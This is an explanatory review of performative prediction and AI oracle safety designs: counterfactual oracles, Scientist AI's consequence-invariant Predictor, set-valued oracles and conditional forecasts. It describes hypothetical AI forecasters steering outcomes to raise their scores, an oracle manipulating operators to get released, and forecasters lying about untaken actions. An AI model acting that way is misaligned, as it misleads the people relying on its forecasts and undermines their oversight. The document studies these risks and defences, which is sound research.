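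Assigning predictions by coin toss is essential for telling whether they affect outcomes or only anticipate them. Suppose a bank's model sorts borrowers into high and low risk, and the high-risk group defaults more often. A good model would produce this difference even if nobody saw its predictions. But if the bank charges borrowers more interest because of the prediction, the higher payments may cause some of the defaults. When the predictions are random, the two groups contain similar borrowers and differ only in what the bank predicted.

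Gower-Winter and Krempl also estimate how many cases the test needs. If the event happens with probability a after one prediction and b after the other, the number of cases in each group is roughly:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

The usual threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84. If one prediction leads to a click 50% of the time and the other 60%, each group needs about 190 cases to reach it. For 50% and 51%, each group needs about 19,200. These samples are still too small for a reliable test, because the expected result only just reaches the threshold and the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires roughly twice as many cases.

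The researchers had trouble finding real data for the test because companies rarely assign predictions at random. The closest they found came from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Placement affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was negligible, with a correlation of about 0.004. The test detected it only 9% of the time in repeated samples of 10,000 cases, and about half the time in samples of 100,000.

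ZOZOTOWN's data therefore offer little support for the idea that recommendations strongly steer people. They are also only weak evidence against it, because moving a shirt from left to right is a much smaller intervention than choosing what someone sees for months.

The test can also miss the kind of influence that would help a predictor most. Suppose that after one of the two predictions, half the users click 90% of the time and the other half click 10% of the time, while after the other prediction every user clicks 50% of the time. The average click rate is 50% in both groups, so the test detects nothing. But the entropy of a click has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47 for every user who received the first prediction. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test assumes a uniform effect and cannot rule out influence that varies between people. To detect such influence, a company would have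 to compare outcomes within groups of similar users, which takes more data.

In medicine, it would be unethical to give doctors random predictions that a patient is going to die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest instead randomising which doctors have access to a model. This measures the effect of having the model, which is usually what the hospital needs to know, but it does not separate the effects of individual predictions.

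### Trials that give false confidence

Organisations often try a model on a small group before releasing it widely. The trial can mislead them if that group reacts to the predictions differently from everyone else. In the worst case that Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Performative Learning Theory*, people in the trial make the predictions come true, while the wider population makes them false.

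Suppose a job centre tests a model that predicts who will stay unemployed. In the trial region, caseworkers give up on people with a forecast of 80%, and 80% of them stay unemployed. In the rest of the country, caseworkers send people with the same forecast on an effective training course, and only 50% stay unemployed. The model's log loss for this group is 0.72 bits in the trial region and 1.32 bits elsewhere, where forecasting 50% for everyone would give a loss of only 1 bit. Retraining on the trial data wouldn't help, because the forecast already matches the unemployment rate in those data.

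Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how much worse a model can do outside the trial, based on the trial's size and the share of people in it whose data changed after the predictions. They illustrate one of these limits with German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Two weeks later, at least one recorded detail had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). From this the researchers calculate, with 95% confidence, that the model's loss on the original population exceeds its loss on the trial data by at most 0.3 nats (units of log loss with natural logarithms). Random sampling accounts for 0.01 nats of this limit, and possible reactions to predictions account for the other 0.29.

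That guarantee is weak, since a forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of just 0.69 nats. The theorem assumes very little about how people react, so its guarantee must hold even for the worst possible reactions. The example also does not measure the influence of real predictions, because the records contain none. It uses a change in someone's data in place of a reaction to a prediction.

In a second illustration, the researchers simulated a job centre that trains between 1% and 50% of 41,585 people, starting with those at highest risk, and assumed that everyone trained finds work. The more people the centre trained, the weaker the guarantee became. Rodemann and colleagues see this as a general trade-off in which a model that changes more people's lives leaves its owners with less reliable data about the population.

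They recommend releasing the model fitted before anyone reacted, and using the trial to estimate how many people will react. This gives the strongest guarantee, though not necessarily the smallest error. If the rest of the country reacts as the trial region did, a model retrained on the trial would probably predict better. An organisation can test whether people react the same way in different places by running trials in several of them.

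### AI forecasters with an audience

Hospital and job-centre models each answer one narrow question, but AI systems can now forecast almost any event in the news, the best of them about as well as the most skilled people. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports results from ForecastBench, a comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute. On the ForecastBench index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50.

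| Forecaster | ForecastBench score |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people, on average | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 |

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering newer ones, so ForecastBench adjusts for differences in difficulty. This adjustment becomes less reliable over time, according to ForecastBench. Even so, AI forecasters are now good enough that people have reason to act on their predictions.

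How much people's reactions to a forecast could change the result depends on the question. A published probability is unlikely to affect whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030, which is one of Harford's examples. A forecast that a bank will fail could contribute to the failure if depositors read it and withdraw their money. Harford reports that AI systems forecast interest-rate decisions no better or worse than the market does. Those forecasts fall somewhere in between, since traders who relied on them could move market prices, but a central bank would still set the rate. Harford also quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who points out that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there. Her remark applies to both forecasting systems and the companies that own them, since a company could profit from making a forecast come true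 even if training had given the system no incentive to do so.

A tournament score does not show how developers trained a forecaster. If they trained it only on questions that were already settled, the training did not reward it for influencing outcomes. But if they reinforced published forecasts that scored well, or chose the next version by its rank on a public leaderboard, they could have rewarded influence on any question where readers of the forecasts had affected the outcome.

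A little influence could change the ranking. The reference points Harford gives fit an index of 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average quadratic penalty. By that formula, a score of 68.8 means a penalty of about 0.097. Suppose an AI forecaster could affect one question in a hundred, and on each of these it raised the chance of an outcome from 80% to 94% and correctly forecast the new chance. Its average penalty would fall by about 0.001 and its score would rise by 0.17 points, enough to overtake the typical superforecaster without any gain in skill.

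Today's scores may not reflect any such effect, and it would be hard to produce on most tournament questions. Developers could look for it by checking their records for which forecasts were public before the event, who had access to them, and whether the results were used in training or in choosing the next model.

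## Designs that keep a forecast's effects out of its score

If readers' reactions can improve a forecaster's score, the developer can try to change what the score measures, for example by scoring only forecasts that nobody has read. A more ambitious approach lets people read every forecast but keeps the effects of their reactions out of training.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and acts only to maximize its reward. They also assume that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. If its operators always switched it off before reading its answer, it would have no incentive to manipulate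 them, but it would also have no incentive to answer correctly.

Their counterfactual oracle avoids this by occasionally erasing an answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits to see what happens and scores the answer. On every other occasion the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer. So the reward is:

reward = S(answer, outcome) if the answer is erased, and 0 otherwise

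An erased answer cannot affect the outcome because nobody has read it. In the notation of the theorems on self-fulfilling forecasts, f is constant whenever the oracle is scored, so the slope of f is zero and the influence term disappears. Under a proper scoring rule, the oracle then gets its best expected score by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

Scoring only unread forecasts protects against more than a stop-gradient does, because even an oracle that searches for the forecast with the best expected score can't raise that score by causing alarm. Its forecast of a bank run can cause withdrawals only if depositors read it, and in that case the oracle earns nothing.

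#### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, whose profits range from 0 to 25 when nobody reads the forecast. When investors and customers do read it, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to forecast the profits, receiving feedback only on forecasts that were erased.

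Take a company that would make 10 if nobody read the forecast:

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 13 | 10 | 14.8 |
| 17.5 | 10 | 17.5 |

The trained oracle forecasts 10, people read it, and the company makes 13. A forecast x would stay true after publication only if x = 7 + 0.6x, which gives x = 17.5.

In the experiment, the error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. Even a perfectly trained oracle publishes a forecast that is too low by 30% of the unread profit, the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast. Across the 26 companies, this gives a mean squared error of about 19. More training can't reduce this error, because the oracle is already predicting the unread profit correctly. The design removes the incentive to steer profits, but it makes the forecasts people read inaccurate.

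That loss matters to an investor, but less to someone who wants a warning. In the earlier example, a student has a 40% risk of dropping out without extra help, but the self-consistent forecast is 26.7% because the school reacts to it. A counterfactual oracle would report 40%, the figure the school needs to decide whether to help. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the same point about forecasts of danger, which people ask for in the hope of proving them wrong.

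#### What erasure costs

The automatic system has to be able to check every erased answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone must give the treatment even after the answer is erased, or the oracle learns nothing useful about it. The system must also resist manipulation, since it still reads the erased answers when no one else does.

Erasures also have to be rare for the oracle to be useful, which makes learning slow. If the operators erase one answer in a hundred, they have to ask 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers.

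Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the question to another oracle when the main oracle's forecast is erased. Suppose a backup oracle always answers in that case, and forecasts a profit of 10. People read that forecast, the company makes 13, and the main oracle learns to forecast 13. If the backup has its own backup that forecasts 10, the first backup learns to forecast 13 and the main oracle learns to forecast 14.8. As the chain grows, the main oracle's forecast approaches 17.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was meant to exclude.

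Holtman proposes a version in which the erasures are imaginary. The oracle picks its answer by planning in a model of the world where people always see a blank screen, while real people see every answer. The learning system must then predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having observed it. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to a different question, since depositors who read a weather forecast learn nothing from it about their bank. This could avoid many real erasures. But if the oracle is wrong about what happens when nobody reads its answer, no outcome will directly reveal the mistake, whereas a real erasure would.

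Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers. This limits the damage an answer can do, but people read the answer before the oracle is rewarded, so it still has an incentive to steer the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely.

### Cutting the path from answer to score

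*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to show what erasure changes. When a forecaster is trained on outcomes it can affect, arrows run from its answer to the state of the world and from there to its reward. In the paper's example, a system predicts that a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. If traders trust the prediction enough, the company goes bankrupt and the system receives full reward.

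For the counterfactual oracle they draw a twin network, which contains two copies of the world:

answer → actual world

answer → reward ← counterfactual world

The two copies of the world start from the same circumstances, but nobody reads the answer in the counterfactual copy. The reward depends only on how the answer compares with the counterfactual world. No path runs from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so by the graphical criterion the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

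Path-specific objectives apply the same idea more generally. The designer decides which causal paths from a system's output to its score should count, and calculates the effect along every other path as if the system had given a default output. For example, Everitt and colleagues rewarded their recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions, so its effect on those opinions no longer counts.

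A forecast's target depends on the choice of default. With a blank page as the default, the company forecaster is a counterfactual oracle and answers 10. The default could instead be the last forecast that people read. If that was 10, the new forecast's target is the profit that follows when people read 10, which is 13. With 13 as the next default, the target is 14.8, and later targets are 15.9, 16.5 and so on, approaching 17.5, the forecast that stays true when published. No forecast in this sequence can change its own target, so none gains from exaggeration. In the bank-run example, the same procedure would lead to 10% or 90% depending on where it started, as retraining did. Cutting the path from a forecast to its own target therefore removes the reward for steering, but it doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast people end up with.

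A twin diagram also covers only one question at a time. The answers people read today can affect the outcomes that tomorrow's erased answer is scored against. Suppose a news app uses a counterfactual oracle to forecast clicks, and the published forecasts gradually make readers more predictable. The oracle's loss on erased forecasts then falls, even though no erased forecast influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke end the episode after each question, so their oracle cannot benefit from this effect. But if a company gave several oracles separate audiences and kept the one with the lowest loss on erased answers, it would be rewarding the influence of the answers people had read.

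### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a general-purpose system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. They recognised that when several forecasts would each come true if issued, even a pure predictor effectively chooses among them. Part of their remedy was to ask for predictions under a counterfactual assumption. For example, a user would ask how likely a bank run is, assuming the answer will be deleted, without actually having to delete it.

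This fails if the assumption contradicts what the predictor knows. The conditional probability of a run is the probability that the run and the assumption are both true, divided by the probability that the assumption is true. If the data establish that the newspaper prints every forecast, both probabilities are zero and any answer is valid. A hidden goal could then determine the answer without reducing accuracy. The 2025 proposal is to reject questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely improbable. For a newspaper that always prints its forecasts, that could rule out the counterfactual question.

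*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal design. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and estimates the probability that it is true. The Predictor's training data distinguish established facts from claims. A measured temperature goes in as a fact, while a newspaper's claim goes in only as the fact that the newspaper made it. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and fixed prior beliefs.

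*The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero's plain-language account of its design, uses a footballer to illustrate the incentive the design is meant to avoid. Someone who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result can forecast that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Training the Predictor on records of past matches gives it no reward for influencing a result to match its forecast.

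Bengio and colleagues call the required training "consequence-invariant". Informally, this means developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The ban covers predicted and desired consequences as well as observed ones. It applies to the training score, the updates, and the choice among checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

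| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Training the Predictor to forecast the effects of publishing a forecast | Rewarding it because a published forecast had good effects |
| Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error on the fixed dataset | Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error after deployment |
| Using later outcomes as data in a new training run | Feeding them back into the current run |

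The ban on choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment matters even if no gradient update rewards the Predictor for its influence, because that choice is an outer loop that can still select for influence.

#### Published forecasts as interventions

The Predictor still has to model the effects of its forecasts. Suppose a newspaper publishes a 90% forecast of a bank run. A reader might reasonably infer that the bank was already in trouble. But to find out what publishing the number causes, we should imagine someone setting it from outside, which changes what depositors do next and reveals nothing about the bank's past. Statisticians write this intervention as do(forecast = 90%).

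Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer questions of this form and to change only its beliefs about the future in response to the intervention. In the bank example, the Predictor could then estimate f(p), the chance of a run after forecast p, for each possible p. A stop-gradient prevents the effects of published forecasts from feeding back into the Predictor's training.

The Predictor has to learn these effects from past events, so the design assumes that future events follow the same causal mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the data small artificial cases in which a forecast influences its own outcome.

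Ordinary program code, which they call the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that the Predictor still endorses after taking publication into account:

q = Q(run | do(forecast = q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate. In the bank-run example, the Scaffold would find 10%, 60% and 90%. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the Scaffold publishes one that comes as close as possible. For the event that happens only when the forecast is below 50%, the closest is 50%, which misses by 50 percentage points.

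#### The formal definition

Bengio and colleagues also give consequence-invariance a mathematical definition, based on shuffling possible futures. A shuffle σ rearranges all the possible worlds without changing their past or the prior probability of any event. Given a Predictor Q, the shuffled Predictor σQ answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled version of it. A training score J is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle:

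J(σQ) = J(Q)

A training process is consequence-invariant if an update from σQ to σQ′ is always exactly as likely as an update from Q to Q′. This condition is meant to stop training from favouring one of several futures that were interchangeable beforehand. The Bayesian posterior meets the corresponding condition for predictors, because shuffling such futures with σ changes neither the data, which lie in the past, nor the prior.

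They illustrate the definition with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor forecasts a chance between 25% and 75% that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual chance, so the Predictor can influence where the marker goes. Swapping left and right is a shuffle, so a Predictor that passes the test must forecast 50% when the marker is at zero, and it must mirror at −3 any push it gives at +3. It cannot drive the marker towards +5 from both sides, because that would require a push to the right at zero.

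Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor could still drive the marker towards zero, since that pattern is its own mirror image. This exception is serious for a predictor's incentives because the mirror test then permits steering that makes the marker more predictable. If the Predictor forecasts 50% everywhere, its log loss is 1 bit per step. If it instead forecasts a 75% chance of moving towards zero, the marker moves that way 75% of the time, and the average loss falls to 0.81 bits per step everywhere except at zero.

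The same problem affects the training score. If developers scored Predictors by their log loss after deployment, mirror-image Predictors would get equal scores, so the mirror test would not catch them, though other shuffles might. But Bengio and colleagues' argument for the definition concerns a score that favors one of two equally probable outcomes, and a score that rewards predictability may favor neither. They say the exact relation between the formal definition and the informal ban still needs work. For now, the explicit ban on using deployed error provides the protection against rewarding predictability.

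### The bound on dangerous predictors

A training process that never rewards harm could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of this. Designers first specify a harmful event, such as a system escaping human oversight. Before the Scaffold publishes an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much publishing it would raise the log-odds of that event compared with giving no answer. Raising a risk from 1% to 2%, for example, adds about 0.7 to its log-odds. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm, over the whole period of use, by more than a second threshold.

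They then group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that, at every stage of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictor's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the overall probability of a dangerous Predictor, which is an average over the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which doesn't constrain a probability at all.

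The argument therefore depends on C and R both being small, which Bengio and colleagues do not prove. They argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only through an accidental correlation. R should be small, they argue, because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

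They call this number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the independence assumption behind the number is very generous, because a guardrail that had learned to underestimate the danger of gradual influence would probably make most of these mistakes together. If a single such flaw produced all 10,000 mistakes and occurred in 1% of Predictors, R would be at least 1% in that band. The technical appendix acknowledges that this rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

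R is also hard to measure. Almost no randomly initialised network forecasts as well as a trained one, so sampling networks at random would yield too few in the low-loss bands to estimate how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching those bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove the claim.

They are explicit about how much the argument leaves out:

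- It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor.
- It judges danger by the Bayesian posterior, which may itself fail to recognise a hazard.
- It assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the dataset to produce harmful forecasts.
- It does not show that a series of individually acceptable answers is safe in combination, or that several Predictors are safe together.
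- It does not establish the safety of agents that others build on top of the Predictor.

The design is also a set of requirements, not a working system. Bengio and colleagues have not completed an algorithm for sorting raw text into facts and claims, and they say consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a Predictor's behaviour.

The bound also does not directly address a mild preference for predictability. A Predictor that slightly narrowed its readers' tastes would count as dangerous only if the designers had listed that as a harm. Narrowing tastes might also require far less coordination than escaping human control, which would weaken the argument that such Predictors are rare.

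### Successive rounds of training

The rule against using consequences applies to a training run with a fixed dataset. A company would presumably train a new Predictor periodically, and the new dataset would record how people had responded to the old Predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow this if the outcomes enter the dataset as ordinary observations.

Collecting new data does not by itself restore the reward for influence. A new Predictor will learn about any habits readers picked up from its predecessor's forecasts, but its training does not reward either Predictor for changing those habits.

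Developers can bring back credit for a forecast's effects through the choices they make between training runs. Suppose a company has two training recipes, which differ in their priors or in how they sort the data, and uses each to make forecasts for a separate group of readers. If it then adopts the recipe whose Predictor has the lower loss on the new data, it may be rewarding the one that made its readers easier to predict. This can happen even if each run followed the rule exactly and the new dataset was fixed when the company made the comparison. The dataset still contained the effects of the forecasts, so the company has in effect chosen by deployed error.

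Such selection is weak compared with millions of gradient updates, but it can still matter. Suppose one recipe in ten makes readers more predictable, and the company tries eight at a time. If such a recipe always wins when one is present, the company has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, chance of adopting one. Keeping the best of eight can multiply the probability of any trait by at most eight, so over ten rounds the limit is 8¹⁰, about a billion. That increase would hardly matter if the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor started at 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but it could make one likely if the chance started at one in a billion.

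Choices about which data to collect could have a similar effect. If the company stopped collecting records on readers whom its Predictor forecast badly, the Predictor's measured error would fall, and later Predictors would learn mostly from people who were easy to predict. Bengio and colleagues assume neutral data collection, so their argument does not cover this case.

A company could reduce the problem by comparing recipes on records from before any recipe was in use, or on people none of them had influenced. Both remedies become harder as forecasts spread, because old records go out of date and fewer people remain unaffected. Rotating Predictors among audiences, as in context swapping, would work only while the audiences remained interchangeable.

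Bengio and colleagues analyse a single run, so their theorem does not settle how a series of runs would behave. Their rule could naturally be extended to ban selection based on error in deployment between runs as well as within them. That would be a considerable sacrifice for a business, because a model's owners usually most want to know how well it performs in use.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

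Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that counterfactual questions rest on a false premise, because people who ask an oracle a question intend to read the answer. If reading the answer affects the outcome, an answer that assumes no one reads it can't be relied on to describe what will happen. This is tolerable for warnings, since people want to know what would happen if no warning were given. It is a defect for an investor who receives a profit forecast of 10 and then sees a profit of 13 because reading the forecast changed the result.

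The alternative is to look for an answer that remains true after people read it, but there may be several. Heitzig describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle gave them. The oracle's choice therefore affects the company's chances, and nothing in her question determines which forecast it should choose. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit this freedom, for instance by choosing forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

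Bengio and colleagues leave the decision to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. It might publish whichever fixed point has the lowest predicted probability of harm, which for the bank would be 10%. This is steering, but the designers do it openly and can be held responsible.

#### Answering with a range

Heitzig would rather remove the decision. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set.

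Requiring the outcome's probability to fall somewhere in the reported set is not enough. For the startup, the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet that condition, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% always meets it but is useless.

Heitzig therefore considers how people might narrow the answer down. Someone who hears "10% to 30%" may settle on 10%, or on 20% to 25%, and act on that. If C is the reported set and f(C′) is the probability that results when people settle on the smaller set C′, then the answer must satisfy:

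C = the set of all f(C′), for every C′ contained in C

Heitzig's oracle answers with a set of values. The result falls within this set however people read the answer, and every value in the set would result from some reading. The empty set counts as one of the readings and represents the oracle giving no answer. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set of this kind always exists, and the oracle reports that set.

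Suppose the answer has to be an unbroken range. Suppose also that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome's probability, the response has no jumps, and people react to a range no more extremely than to the individual forecasts in it. The range then runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point reached by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability it produces. For the fictional company's profits, the same construction gives a range from 10, the counterfactual answer, to 17.5, the self-consistent one.

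For the bank, suppose the chance of a run is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast. The response rises steadily between the fixed points, so the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Published forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 30% | 24.6% |
| Audited choice of the least harmful fixed point | 10% | 10% |
| Smallest self-consistent range | 10% to 30% | Between 10% and 24.6% |
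| Range that includes every fixed point | 10% to 90% | Between 10% and 90% |
| Score maximiser | 100% | 94.6% |

Heitzig offers the widest range as an alternative because the smallest one can omit some self-fulfilling forecasts. He leaves open which is better. The widest range treats all self-fulfilling forecasts equally, but it would be of little use to a depositor.

His own calculation for the startup assumes that people dislike ambiguity, that the founder has a 40% chance of success with no forecast, and that a vague answer pulls her chance back towards 40%. If the answer doesn't have to be an unbroken range, the smallest one is everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points up to 40%. The answer that includes every fixed point is 10% to 90%, and announcing it gives her a 41% chance of success.

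#### How much choice remains

Heitzig's rule determines the oracle's answer once the oracle has estimated how people would react to each possible answer, so the result depends heavily on those estimates. In the bank-run example, if the chance of a run with no forecast is 59%, the rule gives a range of 10% to 59%. If that chance is 61%, the range is 61% to 90%. An error of two points could replace a mostly reassuring answer with an alarming one. The estimates are also hard to check, because people can observe only what happens after the answer the oracle actually gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

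Audited choice depends on the same estimates and on a prediction of harm. Someone must also decide what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question that they do not resolve. But audited choice produces a single number. Heitzig presents his rule as a possible criterion for the Scaffold, but acknowledges that the Scaffold publishes one output, whereas his oracle reports a set. If an app needs one number to rank its stories and takes the midpoint of the range, its programmer has still chosen which forecast to use.

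The content of the audited rule matters as much as the fact that it is written down. Suppose the Scaffold broke ties by publishing the fixed point with the lowest expected loss, a rule easily mistaken for a preference for accuracy. It would choose 10% or 90%, where the entropy is 0.47 bits, over 60%, where it is 0.97 bits. The system would again favour predictable outcomes, even if the Predictor's training had introduced no such preference. An auditor could at least find the preference by reading the code, which is much easier than finding it in the weights of a trained network.

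## Conditional forecasts and competition between forecasters

A forecast that a patient will die usually affects the patient only by changing what doctors do. A hospital can ask for conditional forecasts, one for each treatment it might give, instead of hiding the forecast or choosing among several that would each come true if issued. A counterfactual oracle's answer is a special case, conditional on nobody reading it.

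Hudson describes an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above 70% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the closest a forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients. A pair of conditional forecasts, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, is accurate and lets the doctors see that they should provide the care.

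### When conditioning works

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the exact condition. Let F be the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome. Then conditioning on the action works if:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

In words, once the action is known, changing the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome.

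Their example is an epidemic. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and that an outbreak follows if and only if there is no distancing. Any forecast that gives a single probability of an outbreak is then wrong. But a conditional forecast of 100% without distancing and 0% with it is correct whatever the government does.

The condition can fail in two ways. First, people who read an alarming forecast may stay at home without a government order, so the forecast affects the outbreak directly. Second, the action and the outcome may have a hidden common cause. Suppose the government also imposes distancing when hospitals privately report a surge. If it imposes distancing after a reassuring forecast, a surge was probably the reason, so an outbreak is more likely than if it had acted on an alarming forecast. Boeken and colleagues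 prove that if we know only which variables affect which, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the action separates the forecast from the outcome.

A newspaper's forecast of a bank run does not meet this condition, because thousands of depositors react to it in their own ways. A central bank that privately asks what would happen with and without an emergency loan comes much closer to meeting it.

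### A reason to lie about the other action

Conditional forecasts create a new problem, which Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. A decision maker can take one of two actions. The first leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and the second 25% of the time. The decision maker takes whichever action has the better forecast, and scores the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened:

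| Forecast for action 1 | Forecast for action 2 | Action taken | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | 1 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 25% (honest) | 2 | −0.56 |

The forecaster scores better by understating how well the first action would turn out, because the result of the second is easier to predict. Nobody will discover the lie, since the first action is never taken and the forecast for the second is accurate. In the intensive care unit, the same incentive would lead a forecaster to claim that extra care raises the chance of death above 90%. The hospital would withhold the care, and the forecaster's expected loss would be 0.47 bits instead of 0.72.

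Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to say which ones are good. With two outcomes, this means that an accurate forecast has the same expected score at 30% as at 70%, and by strict convexity the expected score is lowest at 50%. A forecaster therefore prefers an action with a 25% chance of success to one with a 50% chance.

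A designer who is willing to label outcomes as good or bad can do better. Suppose a forecast that gives the good outcome probability p scores 2p − p² if that outcome occurs and −p² if the bad one does. This rule is strictly proper, and an accurate forecast has an expected score of p². In the example, the expected score is 0.25 for the honest forecast and 0.06 for the lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a simpler arrangement, in which a company offers an expert a share of the profits and asks which investment to make.

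Both arrangements give the forecaster a stake in what happens, which people who want a pure predictor are trying to avoid. They also require the decision maker to specify how good each outcome is. Hudson points out that this is often hard and that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or reports wanting.

### Testing actions at random

The lie in the example works only because nobody tests the first action. Chen and colleagues prevent this by giving every action some chance of being taken, and dividing the score by that chance:

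score = S(forecast for the action taken, outcome) ÷ probability of taking that action

When the decision maker takes an action that had a 1% chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 100, which cancels out the low probability. The forecaster's expected score is therefore the same as if the decision maker had tried every action and added up the scores. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the honest forecast now has an expected score of −1.26 and the dishonest one −1.48, and the forecaster can't change either figure by influencing which action is chosen.

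Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. Students have reason to prepare for every question if each has some chance of being picked and counts for more when it was unlikely to be picked.

They also prove that ensuring honest reports requires every action to have some chance of being taken. Two experts who disagree only about an action that is never taken expect the same score from any given report, so the same report is best for both even though it can't be honest for both.

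This makes the remedy harmful. If the intensive care unit withheld extra care at random from 1% of the patients described above, about seven more in every 1,000 would die. A smaller chance does less harm but yields less information, since an action with a one-in-a-million chance is tested about once in a million decisions. People might also refuse to carry out a disastrous action chosen at random. A forecaster that expected them to refuse could lie about that action without penalty.

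The method is more practical when all the possible actions are tolerable. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used decision scoring rules of this general kind to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision.

### Taking the entropy out of the score

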